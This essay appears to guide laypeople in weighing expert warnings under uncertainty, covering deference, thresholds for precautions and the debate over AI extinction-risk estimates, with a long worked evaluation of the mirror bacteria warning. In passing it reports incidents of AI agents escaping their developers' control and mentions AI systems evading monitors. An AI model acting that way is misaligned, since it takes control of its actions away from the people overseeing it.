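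Yudkowsky's test lowers the result here only because these experts support the warning. If they had reassured her instead, trusting them less would have raised her credence. The factor of 10 is also a guess, and it should be much smaller if most of the experts copied their opinions from a few colleagues.

An AI system can be one of the sources that a person weighs. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange considers whether the output of a highly reliable system should replace the user's own reasons, and argues that the objections to such replacement are stronger for AI than for human experts. A good statistical record can make a system look infallible, its output may come with no reasons that a user can examine, and it lacks the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal a human expert's mistake. Lange would have users defer by default to a system with demonstrated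 reliability in its field, unless the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not take into account. He thought that few systems then in use met his standard, though some that read medical images came close. A chatbot's estimate of the chance of human extinction falls under the first exception, however accurate the system is on other subjects, because nobody can validate such estimates. A layperson can still use the system to find arguments and objections, and then check them.

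### Keeping two credences

A person who defers to others can pass on their opinions as if they were her own. Suppose Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4, and only Beatrice moves to 0.6 out of modesty. A third peer, Charlie, has studied the question himself and reached 0.4. He hears 0.8 from Adam and 0.6 from Beatrice, averages them with his own figure, and gets 0.6. The average of the three original opinions is 0.53. Charlie's figure is higher because Beatrice's 0.6 already includes Adam's opinion, so he has counted Adam one and a half times. In a larger group, this can produce a consensus around a view that few people would have reached for themselves.

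Lewis's remedy is for each person to keep two figures, her credence "by my lights", which is her own impression of the evidence, and her credence all things considered, which also allows for what everyone else thinks. For example, she might think an argument for an AI catastrophe is about 30 per cent likely to be right, but put the risk at 8 per cent because many informed people find the argument weaker. The first figure is more useful to anyone collecting opinions, but she should act on the second. When a survey asks for a single probability, readers can't tell which figure a respondent gave, or how much of the agreement comes from respondents deferring to other people.

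Keeping the figures apart also lets a researcher work on an idea she thinks is probably wrong. Dellsén argues that such independent work makes expert consensus more reliable. The benefit goes mainly to others, so it is a better reason to investigate a question than to trust the result. Keeping two figures may be hard, though. Lewis suspects that some people make discoveries only because they are overconfident, and could not spend years on a theory they expected to fail.

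The economist Scott Sumner, whose criticism of the Bank of Japan had persuaded Yudkowsky, thinks economists like him should develop their models without regard to the consensus, because that is how the profession improves. But he says that if he were dictator, he ought to carry out the policy most economists favour rather than his own. Viewing the question as an outsider would, he sees no objective reason to prefer his opinion to that of Paul Krugman, an economist who disagrees with him.

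## Acting when neither source settles the matter

Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance of a fire in her house this year does not believe there will be one, but she still fits a smoke alarm. Her evidence determines what she should believe, but what she should do also depends on how bad a fire would be and how much the alarm costs. Similarly, a layperson who thinks a warning has a 1 per cent chance of being right can truthfully say she doesn't believe it and still have good reason to support precautions.

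### Which precautions a small credence can justify

Suppose a technology might cause an accident that kills a million people. Economists compare deaths with costs by putting a money value on a life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies use about 10 million dollars or more. At 10 million dollars a life, the accident would cost 10 trillion dollars. A government is considering inspections, which would cost 200 million dollars and remove a tenth of the risk, and a ban, which would cost 240 billion dollars in lost benefits and remove four-fifths of it.

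| Chance of the accident | Expected loss without precautions | Loss prevented by inspections (cost $0.2 billion) | Loss prevented by a ban (cost $240 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | $800 billion |

The inspections are worth their cost in every row, but the ban is worth its cost only in the last. A precaution breaks even when the chance of the accident equals the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the accident were certain. That chance is 0.02 per cent for the inspections and 3 per cent for the ban. Someone whose best guess is 1 per cent should therefore support the inspections, even if her guess is ten times too high. She should oppose the ban unless the true chance is at least three times her guess.

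If she considers the three figures equally likely, their average is 3.7 per cent, which is just enough to justify the ban. Yet nearly all of that average comes from the highest figure, and the ban would waste money if either of the lower two were right. If she gave the 10 per cent figure only a one in ten chance of being right, and the 1 per cent figure eight in ten, the average would fall to 1.8 per cent and the ban would no longer be worthwhile. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. The average is still the right figure for calculating expected loss, but she should check how much it depends on a single high guess.

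Jones applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to the risk of human extinction from AI. In the model, a society chooses what share of its income to spend on safety each year for ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's income would remove a quarter of it. The best share is 15.8 per cent of income each year if the risk is 1 per cent, and 8.3 per cent if the risk is 0.5 per cent. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's income in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent.

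Jones's equation gives spending of about 40 per cent of income for a risk of 10 per cent, and none for a risk of 0.1 per cent. The model limits how much good even the first dollar can do, so no spending is worthwhile below a risk of about 0.24 per cent. Some real precautions may be much better value than the model assumes. But a society whose estimate of the risk could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction could get almost any answer from the model.

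### Whether governments should use such estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no existing estimate of AI extinction risk is good enough for a government to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster might justify an estimate to a sceptic.

She could estimate the risk by counting similar cases, as insurers do. People have suggested comparing human extinction caused by AI with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether people could build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

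She could also calculate the risk from a tested theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help researchers estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

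Finally, she could point to her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to extinction, and the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament so far give no sign that it does. They also imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1 per cent. On a wide mix of questions, the two differ only about one time in a hundred, and the cautious forecaster loses very little each time. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the cautious one is worse. Someone with an excellent record could therefore be giving one-in-a-million risks a chance of one in a hundred.

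The problem is less severe if researchers choose the questions for this purpose. If they asked her about 300 events that each had a one in a million chance, she would expect about three to happen and would almost certainly see none. That would expose her habit of giving such events about a 1% chance, but passing the test wouldn't show that someone could estimate the risk from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to tend towards overestimation, partly because of who chooses to work on AI. The same scoring rule gives a forecaster an unlimited penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, but hardly penalises her for overestimating a rare event.

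Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if a company acts on a hunch, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that would help under a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

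Risk analysts share some of these doubts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) concludes that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for setting limits or comparing policies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) presents a more hopeful view, that analysts can reduce the uncertainty by tracing how a hazard leads to harm and estimating the likelihood of each scenario.

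#### Replies

A government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a probability. If it rejects the ban in the table on grounds of cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 3 per cent. It only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below that figure. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued similarly that if the future is so hard to predict, the two writers can't be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. However, a government might also reject a ban because it thinks the ban would fail or be unjust, so the decision doesn't always show what it believes about the danger.

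Another reply is that disagreement among experts is itself a reason for caution. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the example of an aircraft that 30 per cent of experts say will explode and 70 per cent say won't. A passenger would be foolish to ignore the warning just because there is no consensus. Even if she gave the minority only a one in ten chance of being right, she would not board.

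The aircraft analogy shows that disagreement doesn't justify treating a risk as zero, but it doesn't show how much to give up to avoid that risk. The passenger can take a later flight and lose a day, while restricting a technology may deprive millions of people of its benefits for years. We also naturally assume that the experts have inspected the aircraft, whereas many AI researchers have barely thought about extinction.

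In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if its true level may be zero and research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether a war will happen.

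AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the distinction. Two groups of skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, and an unknown fact, such as a leader's plans, could settle that question too. The essay also cites early March 2020, when some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because the forecasts relied on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project thinks people should have acted on their best guess. Karnofsky made much the same argument against waiting for a field of experts to form.

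COVID-19 is only one case, and the essay also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Its better argument is that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend acting that way. Both sides support transparency rules, whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, and the AI Futures Project describes the two critics as "maybe 75% allies". In practice, they disagree mostly about expensive restrictions.

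#### Costly precautions and invented risks

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would take them seriously if they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years. If a high probability justified action by itself, anyone could get costly precautions adopted by inventing a danger. People who warn about AI can answer that they have published arguments, which outsiders have examined and sometimes found persuasive. That is a good answer, but it makes the arguments the reason to act, so a government that hears only the probability has learned very little.

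In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a precaution needs an especially strong justification if it responds to merely anticipated harm, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal law-making. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

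Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials, for instance, would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. They think restricting access to advanced models would delay their spread by a few months at most.

A precaution can also backfire. Suppose the ban in the table has a 60 per cent chance of working as planned and a 40 per cent chance of driving the work into secrecy and raising the risk by half. On average, it would then remove only 28 per cent of the risk, and the break-even point would rise from 3 to 8.6 per cent. Two people who both put the danger at 5 per cent could therefore disagree about the ban, without either making a mistake, because they differ on how likely it is to backfire.

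Kapoor and Narayanan have moved somewhat towards early action. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), written after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, they admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that the threat to cybersecurity called for urgent action even though nobody could yet be certain of it.

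### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The "Pascal's mugging" objection to warnings takes its name from a 2007 blog post by Yudkowsky, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that this is true. The offer is then worth

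10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100

expected happy days, and the wallet is worth only one. The calculation tells Pascal to hand it over. If he lowers his probability, the mugger can promise more. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few symbols can describe a number far too large to write out, so the size of a promise can grow much faster than its plausibility shrinks.

Nearly everyone thinks that Pascal should keep his wallet in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, although philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the expected-value calculation for handing it over. A person can take a 5 per cent risk seriously without settling that dispute. People wear seat belts because of much smaller risks, and they don't need an astronomical loss to justify it.

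One way to tell the two situations apart is to count only the people alive today. Jones does this and still finds large spending on AI safety justified in most versions of the model. An argument that needs trillions of future lives to make up for a one-in-a-billion chance is much more like the mugger's. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning, which would make preventing extinction everyone's top priority however unlikely extinction was.

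Even if the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, one person's donation might reduce it by less than one part in a billion. A single vote in a national election or gift to cancer research also has a very small chance of making a difference, but people don't usually call these Pascal's muggings. In such cases it makes more sense to ask whether the whole effort is worth its total cost.

### Why a community needs people who pursue unlikely ideas

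Besides choosing precautions, a society has to decide whether anyone should keep studying a danger that most experts doubt. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who challenge accepted opinions help everybody reach the truth, because an opinion that nobody attacks never gets a proper test. In his 1990 analysis of what he called the division of cognitive labour, the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that a community can gain from dissenters even when the accepted view is probably right.

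Suppose ten teams want to find out why a type of reactor keeps developing faults. Everyone gives one explanation a 90 per cent chance of being right and another 10 per cent. Each team that studies the right explanation has an even chance of confirming it. If all ten teams study the likelier explanation, the chance that somebody finds the cause is about 90 per cent. If three of them switch to the explanation they think is probably wrong, the chance rises to 98 per cent. Kitcher noted that ambition can produce this division without any planning, because a scientist who joins a neglected approach has fewer rivals for the credit.

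Narayanan and Kapoor complain, in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, that AI researchers herd around popular ideas and that the field sidelined work on neural networks, the method behind today's systems, for decades.

Independent judgement also makes majorities more reliable. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and decide separately, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all copy one person in the group, that falls to 60 per cent.

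These benefits to the group don't make it rational for any member to believe the unlikely idea. Worsnip explains that they would do so only if what a person should believe depended on the consequences of believing it. Many philosophers think it depends on her evidence. Worsnip adds that some of the harm from deference appears only when many people defer, so one person's deference may do no harm. In the reactor example, the three teams can do their work well with a credence of 10 per cent.

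Mill's and Kitcher's arguments therefore support paying someone to investigate a warning that most experts reject, but they don't justify a layperson in believing it. The same applies to the case against AI catastrophe, and funding work on it could be especially useful if few people do it full-time. Researchers on either side should say publicly what odds they would accept, because listeners tend to assume that anyone who spends years on an idea believes it.

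### Actions suited to doubt

Some actions make sense for a person or government that can't settle how large a risk is:

- **Paying for independent checks.** Suppose the government in the first example could find out which of the three equally likely figures was right before it decided on the ban. It would then impose the ban only if the risk was 10 per cent, and its expected net gain would rise from 56 to 187 billion dollars. A perfect answer would thus be worth about 130 billion. Real studies are much less conclusive, but one that was worth even a hundredth of that would justify a budget of more than a billion dollars. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends joint studies by researchers with opposing views, and rules that make companies disclose how people use AI and how it fails.
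- **Deciding in advance what evidence would change the decision.** A regulator could announce that it will tighten the rules if two independent laboratories see an AI system evade its monitors, and relax them if a set of agreed tests finds nothing for three years. Without such a commitment, each side can explain away whatever happens. Astronomers knew which measurements would settle the question about YR4. There is rarely a single decisive measurement for AI, so a regulator would have to name several partial signs.
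- **Preferring steps that can be undone.** A company that delays releasing a model can still release it next year, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman which found that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are irreversible. Delay can do permanent harm too, for instance to patients who die before a new drug arrives. Temporary restrictions also tend to last, so they should have an expiry date. A government can sometimes prepare a costly measure without using it, which is roughly what the AI employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for when they called for tools to slow development.
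- **Starting with measures that would be useful anyway.** *AI as Normal Technology* calls these "no regret" policies, and its examples include early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They will not cover everything, because some measures reduce one danger and increase another. Letting anyone download powerful models may help people to defend themselves against attacks, but would make a system that escaped human control harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously allow such releases for now, and want governments to be ready to change course.

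## A worked evaluation: the warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They warned that mirror bacteria, which don't exist but would be built from mirror-image molecules, could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create them. No one can test the whole claim without creating the danger, and experts disagree about parts of it. A layperson can still work through every step of evaluating it, from splitting it into parts to deciding what to support.

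Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Chemists call this property *chirality*. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Living things recognise, attack and digest molecules largely by shape, so they often can't do this to a molecule's mirror image. A *mirror bacterium*, with all its molecules reversed, would work as well as the ordinary version, but much of what normally kills bacteria might fail to recognise it. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse everything at once.

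### Splitting the warning into claims

Adamala and colleagues don't give a probability. They consider mirror bacteria "likely" to evade many immune defences and predators, but write only that they "cannot rule out" the worst outcome, lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. To judge the prediction, a reader has to choose a definite outcome, such as mirror bacteria killing more than a tenth of humanity.

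| Claim | Evidence so far | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will be able to make one | Chemists have made some mirror molecules, but nobody has built even an ordinary cell from its parts | Expert judgement |
| Immune systems would largely miss it | Experiments on separate mirror molecules, with mixed results | Partly measurable |
| It could survive in the wild | Experiments with ordinary bacteria on mirror-image food | Partly measurable |
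| It would spread around the world | Comparison with invasive species | Speculative |
| It would kill a tenth of humanity | None that is direct | Speculative |

Two of the scientists who signed the warning expected mirror bacteria to become possible within 10 to 30 years (*Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, Think Global Health). *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (The Scientist) reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser held a roundtable where there was some consensus that mirror organisms were at least decades away (Government Office for Science, *Mirror life*, 2025). Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms well beyond present-day science. He reported in Nature (Zhu, 2025) that his group had needed nearly four years to make a single mirror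 protein fragment.

**Immune evasion.** The immune system usually has to cut up a foreign protein and display the pieces before it can respond strongly. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. In *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, presented at a session for immunologists in April 2026, Stamper reported that published studies mostly show weak responses or none. Some of the weak responses may come from ordinary amino acids that contaminated the samples, so the true response could be even weaker.

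Other results, however, suggest that the immune system could mount some response. At the same session, Wang (2026), in *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life*, described preliminary work in which mice made antibodies to specially prepared mirror peptides (short protein chains), although nobody has shown that these antibodies protect against anything. The immune system can also recognise the mirror-form amino acids in the outer coats of some ordinary bacteria. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but that relying on this limited response would not be ideal. Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, suggests that infections might resemble those in people with severe immune deficiencies.

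All these experiments used separate molecules, and a whole bacterium might behave differently. Zhu notes that the sugar-based molecules in bacteria are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than its proteins would. A bacterium that escapes the immune system might also be bad at causing disease, since its reversed molecules would not fit ours. The British roundtable concluded that the balance between these two effects is unknown. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction for microbiologists, argues, however, that a bacterium needs no toxins to be extremely dangerous if nothing stops it from growing inside the body.

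**Survival in the wild.** Mirror bacteria would almost certainly resist the ordinary viruses that kill huge numbers of bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" of this. It is less certain that they would escape single-celled predators, because many of these swallow whatever they meet, as a sceptic pointed out in slides from a September 2025 workshop, posted by the US National Academies.

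A mirror bacterium would also struggle to eat, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Researchers can study this safely by giving mirror-image food to an ordinary bacterium, which should grow exactly as a mirror bacterium would on ordinary food, because the two situations are reflections of each other. The slides report that one species grew far worse in such a test. They call this example extreme, but describe a "huge growth defect" as the general pattern. Adamala and colleagues answer that many bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that these nutrients are common in nature. Both may be right. A slow-growing bacterium could still spread if little killed it, and nobody has measured how slow growth and a low death rate would balance in soil or seawater.

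**Spread and harm.** The same symmetry argument applies to antibiotics. A reviewer of *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* wrote that mirror forms of the antibiotics tested did not work against ordinary bacteria, which implies that the ordinary forms would not work against mirror bacteria. But some antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and the British roundtable expected a few existing ones to cure mirror infections. Adamala and colleagues and the roundtable agree, however, that nobody could give antibiotics to whole ecosystems. Otherwise, the last two claims rest on analogy.

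### The people who signed

The 38 signatories include two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Their fields include synthetic biology, immunology, ecology and plant science, so they have expertise on nearly every step of the argument, which is unusual for a question that spans several fields. But they worked on the analysis together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 38 independent opinions would be.

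The inquiry also began with people who look for catastrophic risks, and people who do that will find some that aren't real. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity issues including this one.

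Several signatories gave up research they had favoured, and that is better evidence. At a 2019 workshop on ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, participants considered making mirror bacteria a strong contender. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool", the synthetic biologist John Glass told Ornes. Glass later signed the warning. So did George Church, a geneticist whose book *Regenesis* had promoted mirror life, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and abandoned the project the year before the warning, The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports. Most of the group say they were sceptical at first. People rarely abandon their own research goals on weak grounds, although a few signatories may have been swayed by respected colleagues.

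The signatories could give up work on mirror bacteria and still pursue the more profitable part of the field. Adamala and colleagues asked for no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which have promising uses as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. One signatory, Sebastian Oehm, co-founded a company that works on these molecules.

### The people who objected

David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the danger itself. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that mirror peptides had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of existing antibiotics. He expects mirror organisms to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. The workshop slides also say the probability of a catastrophe is "likely much lower than has been argued",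 but they don't give a figure either.

Zhu's main objection is that it is too early to restrict basic research. He accepts that some mirror organisms could be harmful, and has joined more than a dozen researchers in a voluntary commitment to prevent the creation of dangerous molecules or organisms of either handedness. But he proposes waiting to impose restrictions until somebody has assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. He argues that a mirror cell would be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to act. Zhu has an interest in the answer because restrictions could affect his own laboratory, but a reader can assess this argument without relying on his word.

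Other scientists object only that the danger is far off. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, asked several experts that question. One was "terrified", while another answered "Not at all", because nobody had come close to making mirror life. The two may agree about the biology, since a bacterium can be impossible to make today and disastrous if someone makes it in 2050. A forum post, *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, describes a similar confusion about AI in 2019, when alarmists worried that dangerous systems might arrive in a decade and sceptics reassured people that they were at least a decade away.

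Only Perrin and the slides clearly reject the most important claim, that a mirror bacterium would be extraordinarily dangerous. A headline such as "scientists are divided over mirror life" would hide this.

### What institutions did

Part of the warning had already appeared in 1992, when scientists wrote in Science that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*). Little happened for three decades, and the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

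Institutions reacted much faster in 2025. The British roundtable met in January, and five days later the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) briefed the US Congress. Scientists then met in Paris, Manchester and Washington, among other places. The Washington meeting, at the National Academies in September, was the workshop where the sceptic's slides appeared. The National Academies' summary, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), records participants' comments that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking and that views about it varied. It explicitly doesn't claim a consensus.

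By contrast, Imperiale and Casadevall, who did not sign the warning, believe the discussions have produced a consensus that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh any benefits. Both descriptions can be true if people disagree about how large the risk is but agree that it isn't worth taking. Even that agreement may not be universal, since *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Japan where speakers presented estimates of the economic benefits of making mirror life.

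An outsider should check how independent these bodies are of the signatories. Eleven signatories form the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that asked the National Academies to hold the workshop and sponsored the immunologists' session in 2026. The charity also supported a meeting of more than 125 people, described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). Two of the 12 participants at the British roundtable had signed the warning. So had one of the seven people who wrote *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which advises governments on how to explain the danger. These links don't show that anyone controlled the results, and the workshop let sceptics make their case. But a layperson who treated each meeting as a new confirmation would be counting the same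 people several times. Imperiale and Casadevall are a better check, although they too relied partly on the signatories' analysis.

In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board concluded in its brief *Mirror Life* that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and called for international guardrails well before anyone can make it. In July, BBC Science Focus reported that no research group was known to be trying to make it. Proposals for a global moratorium, a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA were still under discussion. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how attempts to control nuclear weapons began only after the United States had used them, by which time many countries were unwilling to give up the option. Governments have a better chance of controlling mirror bacteria because no country has any.

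Researchers have also made some progress on detection. The British roundtable had warned that existing disease surveillance would miss mirror organisms. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect them, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes a light-based test.

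### Checking the argument from outside

A layperson can't judge whether an immune cell would swallow a mirror bacterium, but she can look for gaps between the claims. The best example is the premise that mirror life would hardly interact with ordinary life. Church's book used it to argue that mirror organisms would be safely separate from everything else, and the 2024 warning uses it to argue that nothing would control them. Someone who had noticed this could have worked out that the disagreement depended on whether mirror organisms could find food without interacting with ordinary life. If they can live on nutrients without handedness, the lack of interaction protects them more than it protects us.

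She can also check whether an objection addresses what the warning says. In a discussion of *Biological risk from the mirror world* on the forum LessWrong, a reader who didn't find the idea at all scary had apparently argued that antibodies could adapt to mirror germs. Another commenter agreed that they could, but quoted the passage in *Science* about mirror proteins failing to trigger antibody production. The objection didn't address that failure, and a reader can see this without being an immunologist.

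Zhu's proposal to wait for an ordinary synthetic cell assumes that a mirror cell would come much later. Adamala and colleagues expect the same methods to work for both once the mirror parts are available, so the delay could be short if chemists have already made the parts. Oehm adds that regulators shouldn't draw the line just before the worst outcome, because then even a small violation would put the world at risk. A reader can't tell how long the delay would be, but waiting is safe only if Zhu is right that it would be long, whereas acting early does little harm if the restrictions are narrow.

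The signatories' argument also has a weakness. They ask for mirror bacteria to remain forbidden unless compelling evidence shows they are safe, but some of that evidence might be impossible to get without making them. The British roundtable expected that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life existed. The rule could therefore become permanent even if the danger is imaginary, though that would be a real loss only if mirror bacteria would be very useful.

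### Putting numbers on it

Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, says in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there isn't enough information to estimate the risk definitively. The figures below are therefore invented, to show how a layperson could combine what she has learned and which of her guesses matter most.

She begins with the chance that a mirror bacterium would kill a tenth of humanity *if somebody made one*, since this is what matters for deciding whether anyone should. Suppose she makes these judgements:

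- Before hearing from any experts, she gives a 10 per cent chance that the biology in the warning is right, meaning that mirror bacteria would escape most immune defences and could live in the wild. Those are odds of 1 to 9.
- She thinks the signatories would be six times as likely to issue the warning if the biology were right. The factor would be far higher for 38 independent experts. The odds rise to 6 to 9.
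- The critics' objections halve the odds, to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.
- She finds the argument convincing, but a false argument about immunology would probably convince her too, and the signatories have already weighed this one. She doesn't raise the odds again.
- If the biology is right, she gives a 50 per cent chance that a mirror bacterium gets out of the laboratory, by accident or on purpose, and a 20 per cent chance that it then kills a tenth of humanity. Together these make 10 per cent.
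- If the biology is wrong, she leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of the same disaster by some route she hasn't considered.

Allowing for an unsound argument as before, her credence is

0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.026

or 2.6 per cent. The next table changes one judgement at a time.

| Change | Chance of the disaster if somebody makes a mirror bacterium |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| She starts at 1% instead of 10% | 0.4% |
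| The signatories' support multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 6 | 1.1% |
| She ignores the critics | 4.1% |
| She counts her own reading as well, multiplying the odds by 3 | 5% |
| The chance of escape is 10% instead of 50% | 0.6% |
| An escaped bacterium has a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity | 0.3% |
| That chance is 60% | 7.6% |

The results range from 0.3 to 7.6 per cent, so quoting 2.6 per cent as the risk overstates what is known. Both extremes come from the last link, which has the least evidence. How much one trusts the 38 signatories affects the result less than a guess about what would happen after an escape, something nobody has direct experience of.

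#### What to do about mirror bacteria

The case against making a mirror bacterium holds for every row of the table. Suppose the bacterium would let us make drugs that saved 100,000 lives and couldn't be made any other way. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved if the chance of disaster were above 0.0125 per cent, or one in 8,000. The lowest figure in the table is about 26 times that. Someone who was nearly certain that the biology is wrong and that there is no other route to disaster could get below the threshold, but the present evidence doesn't support that confidence. The assumed benefit is also generous, since Adamala and colleagues think chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means.

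Doubts about feasibility don't weaken this conclusion. If there is a 30 per cent chance that, without restrictions, someone would make a mirror bacterium, the overall risk falls from 2.6 to about 0.8 per cent. But if nobody can make one, a ban on making one would sacrifice almost nothing.

The case for restricting earlier steps is much weaker. Scientists disagree most about a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. Zhu thinks one would greatly speed up drug discovery, while some participants at the National Academies' workshop thought it might be the place to stop. Suppose that banning it would cause 100,000 deaths by slowing drug research. If the ban lowered the chance that anyone ever makes a mirror bacterium by five percentage points, it would prevent about a million expected deaths (0.05 × 0.026 × 800 million). If it lowered the chance by only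 a tenth of a point, it would prevent about 20,000 and do more harm than good. Nobody knows which estimate of the ban's effect is closer, and the workshop's participants listed this among their open questions.

A layperson can therefore support a ban on creating mirror bacteria with some confidence while remaining undecided about mirror ribosomes. She also has good reason to support more research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and how ordinary bacteria cope with mirror-image food. This research doesn't require making a mirror bacterium, and the results could move her estimate of the probability that the biology is right well above or below 25 per cent.

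### What deference or argument alone would have advised

| Date | Deference alone | Argument alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No reason for concern, since the experts who discussed mirror life were mostly enthusiastic | Either conclusion, depending on whether the reader thought about food |
| Early 2025 | Accept the warning, because 38 eminent scientists had signed it and few had replied | Serious alarm, for anyone who could follow the argument and found no flaw |
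| December 2026 | Don't create mirror bacteria, but hold no firm view about how dangerous they are | A wide range of estimates, because experiments support both sides |

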